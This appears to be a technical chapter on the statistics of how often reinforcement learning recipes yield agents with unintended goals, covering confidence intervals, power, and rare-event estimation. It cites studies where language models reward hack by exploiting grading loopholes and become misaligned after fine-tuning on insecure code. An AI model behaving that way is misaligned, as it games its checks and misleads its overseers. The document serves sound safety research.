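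The score may also depend on when training stopped. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) saved models every 2,000 steps as they learned the English question task. Some seeds settled on a rule, but others swung between rules throughout training, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed high and stable. A model that ends at 50% might have been at 10% or 90% a few thousand steps earlier. Scoring several saved versions of each agent would show whether its goal had settled.

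### From rules to goals

All of these clusters appear in language models that give a single answer, not in agents that act over many steps. The arithmetic and multiple-choice results concern whether a model gains a skill, so they resemble differences in capability more than differences in goals. The English and parentheses results are closer to differences in goals, since two rules fit the training data equally well and the seed affects which one a model learns. In these tasks, runs of the same training recipe can split into groups, depending on model size and the mix of training data.

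Agents may be less likely to fall into separate groups. A question can begin with only one auxiliary verb, but an agent in a maze can have two goals and choose between them by distance, as the mouse did with the cheese and the corner. However, a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, so an early preference could affect which experiences it learns from and make runs diverge. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

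The maze agents' public test data could be used to check directly whether goals fall into groups or along a scale. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that about half of one group pursued the line and half the gem, which fits either two clusters or a wide spread centred on 50%. Every agent played 1,000 episodes per pair of objects, so ties would cause little trouble for a dip test. For the 512 white-line agents, the test's 5% cut-off would be about 0.022, low enough to detect a tight minority of around 23 agents. It would not detect Agent-439, the only agent that preferred the white gem.

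## How many training runs are needed?

The number depends on the research question. Estimating how often a recipe produces a proxy goal to within ten percentage points can take about a hundred training runs. Showing that another recipe does so less often can take about a hundred runs of each recipe. Test episodes don't count toward these totals.

### Estimating one proxy share

Suppose that *N* independent runs of a recipe yield *k* agents that pursue the proxy. If the true proxy share is θ, the probability of that count is binomial:

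P(k) = C(N, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(N − k).

The natural estimate of θ is k/N. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true shares consistent with the count, computed by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of experiments. The textbook interval, k/N ± 1.96 standard errors, fails when a few runs all agree. If 5 out of 5 agents pursue the proxy, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to just 100%.

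The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the share at which the probability of a count of *k* or more is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the share at which the probability of a count of *k* or fewer is 2.5%. When every run yields the proxy, the lower limit solves θ^N = 0.025, which gives 48% for five runs and 69% for ten. A recipe that yields the proxy in about half of its runs could therefore plausibly produce five proxy agents in a row.

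The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but computes the standard error from each candidate share instead of the observed one. With p̂ = k/N and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N).

It is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval, but it captures some true shares slightly less than 95% of the time, whereas Clopper-Pearson always does so at least 95% of the time.

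| Proxy agents | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57–100% | 48–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% | 69–100% |
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 35–93% |
| 14 of 20 | 48–85% | 46–88% |
| 35 of 50 | 56–81% | 55–82% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–78% | 60–79% |

Even 14 proxy agents out of 20 cannot rule out a recipe that produces the proxy less than half the time.

For a margin of ±*m*, researchers can use N = 1.96² · θ(1 − θ)/m² runs. The number is largest when the share θ is 50%, where a margin of 10 points takes 97 runs and a margin of 5 points takes 385. Goals rarer than a few per cent need a different calculation, because a 10-point margin gives little information about them.

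*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 training seeds for each variant of its algorithm and gave Wilson intervals for the probability that an agent trained with a new seed would usually reach the second phase of a task. The interval was 92.9–100% when the agents from all 50 seeds did so and 0–7.1% when none did. These intervals describe a capability, but the same calculation applies to a learned goal.

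### Comparing two recipes

Suppose a researcher hopes that a change to the recipe will cut the proxy share from 50% to 30%. The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false positives, each recipe needs

N = [1.96 · √(2θ̄(1 − θ̄)) + 0.84 · √(θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂))]² / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

runs, where θ̄ is the average of the two shares. Here the top line comes to 3.72 and the bottom line to 0.04, so the answer is 93 runs per recipe. Fisher's exact test, which computes its p-value from the counts without a normal approximation, needs about 103.

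With five runs per recipe, Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the counts differ by at least four agents, such as 5 against 1. If the true shares are 50% and 30%, the result is significant in about 4% of experiments with five runs per recipe and about 5% with ten. For about 80% power, the shares must be as far apart as 92% and 8% with five runs per recipe, or 84% and 16% with ten.

Small experiments also produce large differences by chance. If a recipe has a proxy share of 50% and a researcher uses it to train two groups of five agents, the groups' proxy shares will differ by 40 percentage points or more about one time in three.

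Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, so that two algorithms can face the same sequence of starting conditions. If the goals of paired runs had a correlation of 0.3, comparing 50% with 30% would take about 30% fewer runs. Pairing saves nothing if the same seed leads to unrelated goals under the two recipes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with reinforcement learning, analyzes paired yes-or-no outcomes with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ.

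### Advice on average returns

Most published advice on the number of seeds concerns average returns. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same program on a simulated running robot, each run with a different seed, and found a statistically significant difference between the sets (p = 0.031).

Their remedy is a power analysis. The researcher runs a pilot to estimate the standard deviation of the returns, chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, and computes the number of runs needed to detect it. In their example, five runs per algorithm would have had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one in the pilot, and ten runs would have had a 19% chance. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, because small pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In one of their calculations, an estimate 40%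 too low made 7 runs look sufficient when the experiment needed 17.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) gives guidance on how many runs are needed based on the size of the difference to be detected, measured in standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome with probability θ of "yes" has a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)), so one can convert these differences into differences in proxy share.

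| Difference in standard deviations | Runs per algorithm in the guide | Equivalent proxy shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 100 | 62% and 38% |
| 1 | About 20 | 72% and 28% |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 85% and 15% |

The difference between proxy shares of 50% and 30% is only 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than any in the guide. The guide's figure of 100 runs for half a standard deviation is higher than necessary because its simulations skipped from 50 runs to 100. The standard formula gives 63. Advice to use five or ten seeds therefore relies on a larger difference in proxy share than most changes to a training recipe would produce.

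Newer guidance uses the same formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 percentage points in a score takes 16, 44 and 99 seeds per configuration when the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05. For a proxy share near 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, ten times as large, so detecting a 5-point change takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1,570 per recipe.

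A more stable algorithm may reduce the standard deviation of returns, but the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the share of runs with that outcome. Planning doesn't require a pilot to estimate it, because assuming a share of 50% gives the largest possible value and is always safe.

Having two clusters of scores does not by itself reduce power. In the 2019 simulations, a t-test with 20 runs per algorithm detected a difference of one standard deviation 87% of the time for both normal and bimodal scores. However, those simulations shifted both clusters by the same amount. A change to the training recipe may instead move runs from one cluster to the other without shifting the clusters, and power then depends on how much the share of runs in each cluster changes.

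Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a different criterion, the probability that a run of one algorithm outperforms a run of another. They recommend a threshold of 75%, which takes 29 runs to detect with false positive and false negative rates of 5%. For a yes-or-no outcome, with ties counted as half, this probability is one half plus half the difference between the two algorithms' shares of "yes" runs, so a 75% threshold means a difference of 50 points. A 20-point difference gives a probability of 60%, for which their formula gives about 180 runs. That number is too high because the formula assumes no ties.

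Estimating an average can also take far fewer runs than estimating how often an uncommon outcome occurs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a task on which about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. Samples of ten runs included none of these failures about 60% of the time, while 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately. But if 2 of 30 runs failed, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate would be 1% to 22%.

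Some summaries of returns can hide a minority goal completely. The interquartile mean, a popular choice, drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging the rest. If 20% of agents always took the proxy and the others never did, the interquartile mean of their preference scores would be zero.

Confidence intervals designed for averages can also be far too narrow when a few runs agree. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to agree. When three yes-or-no outcomes all agree, as they often do, a t-interval or a bootstrap interval (computed by resampling the observed runs) has zero width.

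### Dividing the budget between runs and episodes

A researcher who has a fixed budget can train more agents or test each one for longer. With *N* agents, *n* independent episodes per agent, an average proxy rate μ and an intraclass correlation ρ (the between-run share of the total variance), the variance of the estimated rate is

μ(1 − μ) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] / N.

If a run costs *c* and a test episode costs *e*, the total cost is N(c + n·e). For a fixed budget, the best number of episodes minimizes the product of [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] and (c + n·e). Setting its derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives

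n = √((c/e) · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

The budget does not appear in the answer, so a richer researcher should train more agents and test each one just as long.

In the simplified maze, a run takes 10 million steps and a capable agent finishes a test episode in about 4. If a test step takes as much compute as a training step, a run takes as much as 2.5 million test episodes. The best number of episodes is then about 1,580 when ρ is 0.5 and about 530 when it is 0.9. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's choice of 1,000 episodes per test was therefore sensible, and under the same assumption those episodes took about a second.

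Testing is sometimes expensive, for example when a person must judge each episode. If an episode costs a hundredth as much as a training run, the best number of episodes per run is 10 when ρ is 0.5 and about 3 when ρ is 0.9.

Extra episodes per agent help little once (1 − ρ)/n is much smaller than ρ. With ρ at 0.5, going from 100 to 1,000 episodes reduces the variance by less than 1%, whereas going from 20 runs to 21 reduces it by nearly 5%. Spare testing time is better used on another pair of objects.

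The formula applies to the average proxy rate. Estimating the proxy share also requires labeling each agent correctly, but this takes few episodes if the goals form clear groups. For example, an agent that takes the proxy 95% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it in five or fewer of ten episodes.

### Stopping early

Researchers would like to stop adding training runs as soon as the answer is clear. However, repeating an ordinary significance test as runs finish and stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, because their guarantee assumes that the data did not influence the number of runs.

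*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) compares algorithms by training them in batches of runs. The researcher first sets the number of runs per batch and the maximum number of batches. After each batch, the test compares the observed difference between algorithms with the differences produced by randomly swapping their labels. The 5% false-positive rate is divided among the checks, so five checks get 1% each. If the difference is large enough, training stops. Otherwise, the next batch begins.

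With a maximum of 30 runs per algorithm, AdaStop needed only five to find a difference between the algorithms SAC and PPO on one simulated robot. On another robot, it used all 30 without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum to at least 30. The test does not assume normally distributed scores, so it can compare yes-or-no labels, but it gives no interval for a proxy share.

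For a single share, a simple solution is to schedule the checks and divide the allowed error equally among them. With checks after 20, 50 and 100 runs, each would use a 98.3% interval instead of a 95% one. If all of the first 20 agents pursued the proxy, the Clopper-Pearson interval would be 79–100% instead of 83–100%, and a researcher who only wanted to know whether the share exceeded half could stop there.

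Another kind of interval remains valid however often the researcher looks. It keeps every share θ for which

C(N, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(N − k) > 0.05/(N + 1).

This works because of the ratio between the probability of the results averaged over all possible shares and their probability under the true share. This ratio has an expected value of 1 after every run, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. Being able to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. Five proxy agents out of five are compatible with a share as low as 38%, and 70 out of 100 give an interval of 54–83% instead of 60–79%.

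### Using a prior

A Bayesian estimate begins with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each share is before the experiment. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and *k* of *N* runs produce proxy agents, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *N* − *k*. Setting both *a* and *b* to 1 makes all shares equally plausible under the prior.

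| Prior | After 5 of 5 | After 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares equally plausible (a = 1, b = 1) | 54–100% | 60–78% |
| Average share of 20% (a = 2, b = 8) | 23–71% | 56–74% |

Each range contains the true share with 95% probability, if the prior is right. After five runs, the choice of prior matters more than the data, so researchers should state the prior and show the result under at least one other. A prior based on earlier runs of a similar recipe can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if the new recipe behaves like the earlier one.

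The calculation does not depend on why the researcher stopped adding runs. However, if the true share is 50%, a researcher who keeps adding runs until the range excludes 50% will wrongly exclude it more than 5% of the time.

### Cheaper runs

Reducing the compute per run often saves more GPU time than any statistical method. The table compares the simplified maze, which takes 40 GPU-minutes per run, with the original, which takes 40 GPU-hours.

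| Aim | Total runs | Simplified maze | Original maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 85% against 15% | 20 | 13 GPU-hours | 800 GPU-hours |
| Estimate a share near 50% to within 10 points | 97 | 65 GPU-hours | 3,880 GPU-hours |
| Detect 50% against 30% with 80% power | 186 | 124 GPU-hours | 7,440 GPU-hours |
| Estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points | 385 | 257 GPU-hours | 15,400 GPU-hours |

These savings assume that a share measured in the small maze also holds in the large one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that their first agent in the simplified maze had the same preference as the original agents, which is weak evidence that the shares match. Training ten agents in the original maze would be a better check and would take 400 GPU-hours. If the share were 80% in both mazes, five or fewer of the ten would be proxy agents only 3% of the time, so that result would suggest the shares differ.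 But if the small maze gave 80% and the true share in the original maze were 60%, this check would miss the difference 63% of the time.

Another possibility is to change the training recipe so that runs resemble each other more. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) made agents act more randomly wherever two of their internal estimates of future reward disagreed. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences between the policies of separate runs by up to a factor of about 100, and the variance of returns by about half. However, runs that agree could all pursue the proxy, and the share of runs that do so may differ between the new recipe and the old one.

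Partial retraining means training one agent most of the way, then continuing from that point with several new seeds. Zhao and colleagues saved computation similarly by resetting only the last layers of a language model. The method assumes that the goal is still undecided when the branches separate. If the shared stage has already settled the goal, every branch will pursue the same one, and even a hundred branches will count as only one run when estimating how goals vary.

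The design effect discounts branches from one shared stage just as it discounts repeated episodes from one agent. If the branches' results have an average correlation of *r*, even an unlimited number of branches is worth at most 1/r independent runs, by Bouthillier and colleagues' formula for runs that share some randomness. It is therefore better to branch from several shared stages than from one.

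Suppose a researcher trains ten maze agents for 90% of the usual time, then finishes training each one ten times with different seeds. This yields 100 agents and takes about as much computing time as 19 full runs. If the goals of agents that share their early training have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 agents provide as much information as 53 independent runs, nearly three times what 19 full runs would provide. At a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to 18 independent runs, so the method has no advantage, and at 0.9 they are equivalent to only 11.

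## How often does a recipe produce a rare unintended goal?

Some unintended goals are so rare that a hundred runs would probably miss them. The clearest example is Agent-439, the only one of 512 white-line agents that capably pursued the white gem over the yellow line. Such a goal is a small risk for a team that trains one agent, but a fine-tuning service, for example, may repeat one recipe for every customer. At a rate of 1 in 512, the chance that at least one of 1,000 customers receives an agent with the unintended goal is 86%.

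### One run in 512

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 case in 512 runs is about 0.005% to 1.1%, or 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. A service with 1,000 customers could therefore expect between 0.05 and 11 agents with this goal. The experiment proves that the recipe can produce the goal and shows that a rate of several per cent is very unlikely, but it does not establish that the rate is 1 in 500.

The precision of an estimated rare rate depends mainly on the number of cases observed. With *k* cases, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so a margin of ±40% (two standard errors) requires about 25 cases. If 1 in 512 agents learns the unintended goal, finding 25 cases would require training about 12,800 agents, which would take almost a year on one processor even in the simplified maze.

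The interval is also valid only for a goal chosen in advance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek chose this one after seeing the data. Suppose that a recipe can produce 1,000 different odd behaviours, each in 1 run in 50,000. Among 512 agents, about ten of these behaviours would appear, nearly all of them once. Each behaviour seen once would have an estimated rate of 1 in 512, about a hundred times too high, and none of the intervals would include the true rate.

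Training new agents would remove this bias, but a small replication would leave the rate very uncertain. If the true rate is 1 in 512, another 512 runs would have a 37% chance of producing no cases.

### When no run shows the goal

If a goal has a rate of θ, the chance that *N* runs all miss it is (1 − θ)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

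The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of 100 runs shows a goal, its rate could still be about 3%. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 3.6%, because it allows only 2.5% for errors in that direction.)

The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a goal at least once.

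| Rate of the goal | Runs needed | Simplified maze | Original maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 39 GPU-hours | 2,360 GPU-hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 199 GPU-hours | 11,960 GPU-hours |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 998 GPU-hours | 59,880 GPU-hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 19,971 GPU-hours | 1.2 million GPU-hours |

These figures assume that the tests would reveal the goal if an agent had it.

The largest recent attempt to estimate failure rates across training runs concerns poor performance rather than unintended goals. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect made-up answers to questions. They combined nine models with four amounts of training data and ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times with different seeds. With one recipe, most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several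 performed close to chance.

It takes at least 59 runs with no failures to show, with 95% confidence, that a recipe fails less than 5% of the time. If one run fails, it takes 93. To show that a goal appears in fewer than 1 run in 500, one recipe would need 1,497 runs in which the goal never appears, about 70% of the 2,124 runs in the whole study.

Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish the number of training runs (including discarded ones), the number that failed, and an upper limit on the failure rate. They surveyed 300 fine-tuned models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found none whose documentation stated how often training fails. The same format would suit an unintended goal that a developer can name and test for.

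### Most flags can be false

Searching for rare agents also produces false alarms. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 agents have a rare goal, and that researchers give every agent 11 tests, as many as the white-line agents took. Each test always catches the rare goal it is designed for but also flags 1% of ordinary agents by chance. If the tests are independent, an ordinary agent has a 10.5% chance of at least one flag, so the tests flag about 104 ordinary agents along with the two real cases. About 98% of the flagged agents are false alarms.

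Retesting can fix this with little extra work. If the researchers repeat the test on each flagged agent using fresh episodes, only about one of the 104 ordinary agents will fail again. That leaves about three flagged agents, including the two that really have the unintended goal, and another round would almost certainly clear the ordinary one. The retest needs fresh episodes because the researchers chose these agents for their results in the old ones.

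An agent's unusual preference tends to look stronger in the data used to find it, even when the preference is real. If all 512 agents had a 50% chance of choosing an object in each episode, the highest score among them would be about 55% with 1,000 episodes each and about 65% with 100. Agent-439 is far outside this range, but a slight preference, like Agent-1983's for a blue line over a red gem, needs a test on new episodes. Those episodes should use new mazes, because repeating the original 1,000 would reproduce any preference that depended on their layouts.

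### Goals that nobody has imagined

The rule of three applies to a goal that researchers can name. They may also want to know how likely the next run is to show something they have never seen. I. J. Good published an estimate of this kind in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next run shows a new kind = n₁ / N,

where *N* is the number of runs so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

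This works because one of the *N* runs, set aside at random, can stand in for the next run. It would be new to the researchers only if no other run was of its kind, which is true of n₁ of the *N* runs. The next run will probably be familiar if every kind has appeared many times, but if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more to come.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten outliers among the 512 white-line agents. Agents 56 and 3824 behaved alike, so they count as one kind of outlier seen twice. The paper lists the other eight separately, although Agent-6406's circular preference is almost certainly noise. The estimated frequency of rare goals depends heavily on what counts as a distinct kind.

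| How to count the kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next run is new |
|---|---|---|
| Every separate entry | 8 | 1.6% |
| Without Agent-6406 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Also merging the two agents that strongly preferred blue, and the two with no colour preference | 3 | 0.6% |
| Only Agent-439, the clearest unusual goal | 1 | 0.2% |

A common approximation for the standard error is √(n₁ + 2n₂)/N, where n₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. This is about 0.6 percentage points for the second row, so sampling error is about as large a problem as the definitions.

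These numbers are only an illustration, because the researchers described the kinds after looking at the agents, and a detailed enough description makes any agent unique. If a kind meant an exact set of 22 measurements, nearly all 512 agents would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. A proper calculation would fix a rule beforehand for sorting every agent into a kind. For example, the rule could give each agent one of four labels on each of the 11 tests: prefers one object, prefers the other, has no preference, or has lost its skill.

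The estimate covers only kinds of goal that the 11 tests can reveal. An agent that avoided the mouse's starting square, or followed a shape that never appeared in the tests, would look ordinary in all of them. The estimate also combines the probabilities of all unseen kinds and doesn't indicate how harmful any of them would be.

### Rare behaviour in one trained model

Researchers have several ways to estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to occur, but the best-tested methods sample inputs to one fixed model rather than training runs.

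Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the inputs that come closest to causing the behaviour. They measure each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls in a nearly straight line as ψ increases at the high end. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have a *p* of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have a *p* of at least 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts a *p* of at least about 0.2% for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000.

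Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. They acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes the forecast sensitive to which queries they drew, and that a small set may not reach the part of the distribution where the line holds.

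The method could in principle apply to training runs. A researcher could score each trained agent by the probability it gives to moving toward the white gem at a fork, then extrapolate from the ten highest-scoring agents. This works only if the rare goal is at the far end of a continuous scale. If Agent-439 belongs to a separate group, the other agents' scores may contain no information about that group's size.

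In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular token as its top output. They study cases where this probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 model calls, and the researchers checked the estimates against results from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

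Importance sampling, their most accurate approach, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a certain input 10,000 times as likely, each occurrence of it counts as 1/10,000 of a case. The method fails when the search finds no input that causes the event.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and uses it to estimate the chance of numbers that would produce the output. One version splits each set of internal numbers into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs, then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones. Activation extrapolation was less accurate than importance sampling, but it does not need an example of the output.

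These methods can't replace training runs, because even a perfect estimate for one agent leaves open how an agent trained from another seed will behave. But they could help label each run correctly. If an agent pursues the proxy on only 1 level in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random levels will miss it 99% of the time. Measuring a goal that is rare across both training runs and levels would require a search over levels for each of hundreds of agents.

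### Making unusual runs more common

Multilevel splitting can also reach rare events, by breaking one small probability into several larger ones. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied it to the internal activations of single language models. Their algorithm keeps the samples closest to the rare event, copies them, varies the copies, and repeats with a higher threshold. It then multiplies the fractions of samples that pass each threshold to estimate the probability.

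To apply splitting to training, a researcher would branch new runs from the most unusual checkpoints. Suppose the researcher trains 100 agents for a third of the usual time and keeps the 10 that lean most toward an odd goal. Branching each of these ten times with new seeds gives 100 agents to train for the second third. The researcher again keeps 10 and branches them, and 20 of the final 100 agents finish with the odd goal. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. This takes as much computing as 100 full runs, which at that rate would produce no cases 82% of the time.

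The 20 successes may all descend from one or two early agents, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 independent successes. The method also needs a score that shows early which runs are heading toward the goal. If some agents that would acquire the goal look ordinary until the last third of training, the researcher will have discarded most of them and the estimate will be too low. Continuing a few randomly chosen low-scoring agents, and giving each a larger weight, would correct this bias but make the estimate noisier. No published study seems to have used splitting to estimate the rate of a learned goal.

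Researchers could also choose unusual starting points, since generating initial networks takes very little compute compared with training them. Suppose that 5% of initial networks share a feature that makes a rare goal more likely. A researcher trains 200 networks with the feature and 200 without it, and finds 10 cases (5%) in the first group and none in the second. The estimated rate for the recipe is 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.25%. Four hundred ordinary runs would have produced about one case.

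But this design gives a poor upper limit. By the rule of three, the 200 runs without the feature are consistent with a rate of up to 1.5% among the 95% of initial networks that lack it, which could add 1.4 percentage points to the total. Weighted sampling measures a known route to the goal more precisely but is worse at detecting other routes. It also requires someone to find the feature, which must matter more than the random choices made during training.

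In a related calculation, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and estimate how likely a random draw of initial weights is to land near it and behave almost identically. They move the trained weights in random directions and record how far the weights can go before the network's predictions change by more than a small amount. They use importance sampling to favour the directions in which the weights can move farthest. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

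This method samples directions around one network, not runs or inputs. Its result would be relevant to how often a goal arises only if training reached each region of similar networks in proportion to its size. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of this assumption is probably false for real networks, but they find weaker versions reasonable. Even if the assumption held, comparing Agent-439 with an ordinary agent would measure only the region around each of them and miss other networks with the same goal. Errors of a few orders of magnitude would be small compared with numbers like these, but they would hide a difference of 1 in 500.

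### Small-scale stand-ins

Researchers can sometimes use a recipe that needs less compute to predict how runs of one that needs more will vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning and may reward hack, meaning they exploit loopholes in the grading. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. The onset varied between runs of the same recipe, so they predicted its distribution.

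Their simulator tracks probabilities instead of training a network. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each step, it draws random attempts and updates these probabilities using rules the researchers fitted to 10 real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the results of eight recipes for a model with 4 billion parameters, which they had trained with ten seeds per recipe to check the predictions.

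The simulator's error for the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs. This is good evidence that small runs can predict typical behaviour and that simulated runs can give a more accurate estimate than a handful of real ones. The evidence about unusual runs is much weaker. For the onset that a fifth of runs come before, the simulator was barely better than the five real runs, with error scores of 0.079 and 0.083 respectively. Ten real runs per recipe were also too few to confirm a prediction about 1 run in 500. And since the simulator has only three categories of behaviour, it can't generate a goal that nobody thought to include.

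*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) goes further by having a forecaster estimate beforehand the probability that fine-tuning will significantly raise a model's rate of misaligned answers. The forecaster receives the definition of a failure mode, sample questions, 1,000 training examples, and the model's initial rate. This method also requires someone to name the failure first, and checking a forecast of 0.2% would again take thousands of runs.

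Even if most agents' preferences carry over from the simplified maze to the original, a rare goal could depend on details that the simplification introduced, such as the pure colours.

### A rate belongs to one recipe

A rate measured across training runs applies only to the recipe that produced them. The data are part of the recipe, so the same procedure applied to new data is a new recipe, as Choi and colleagues point out. They found that one recipe never failed on its original task but failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task.

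Changing only the training method can also change the learned goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese away from the corner in 1% of levels. Agents learned to seek the cheese when training kept returning to the levels where their score fell furthest short of the best possible score, but not when it drew levels at random. Both methods used the same underlying set of levels, so a proxy share measured with one would have been badly wrong for the other.

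Earlier training is also part of the recipe. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. Reversing the order of the stages could substantially change an agent's final preferences. A rate measured on agents trained from scratch may therefore not apply to agents that start with another agent's weights.

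They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of tasks, using the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. This suggests that researchers can predict how changing the recipe will shift the typical agent's preferences. With one seed per agent, researchers can't tell from these data whether the model would predict rare agents.

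Deng and colleagues found that seemingly minor settings also matter: changing only the learning rate, the order of the problems, or the number of attempts per problem could greatly change when hacking took over. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained language models to write insecure code, which can make them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In most affected cases, stopping training earlier avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the models had learned. Three of their 12 open models became misaligned with only one of two seeds. For each of those three models, one misaligned run out of two is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1% to 99%.

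The recipe also includes the rules for choosing an agent. If a team trains ten agents and releases the one with the highest training score, the relevant rate is the share of released agents with the rare goal. This share equals the rate over all runs only if the goal is unrelated to the training score.

After a recipe changes, a short check will catch only a large increase in how often a rare goal appears. Even if the rate rises tenfold from 1 in 512, there is about a one in seven chance that none of 100 new runs will have the goal.

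## Which source of randomness decides the goal?

Nobody knows yet, because no published study seems to have varied the sources of randomness separately and recorded which goal each agent learned. For the maze agents, one seed set both the initial weights and the training levels. Researchers have varied the sources separately to study game scores and test accuracy, and they usually found that no single source decides the outcome. Much of the variation came from how the sources combine or from small chance differences during training.

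If the initial weights decide the goal, a team can reuse the ones that led to good results. If the training levels decide it, the team can look for the levels responsible. If tiny accidents decide it, neither approach works and the team has to test every finished agent.

### What one seed controls

A training program draws random numbers for several purposes, and one seed usually fixes all of them except the last in this table.

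| Source | What varies between runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network's starting point |
| Data or levels | Which examples or levels the agent trains on, and in what order |
| Action sampling | Which moves the agent tries while learning |
| Environment | Random events during an episode |
| Updates | Which stored experiences go into each update, and which units dropout (a method that randomly switches off parts of the network) disables |
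| Hardware | Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic |

Rounding differences arise because a computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. In *Forking* (2026), a study of language models, repeated runs with the same seed differed in training loss by about 0.00001 at the second step.

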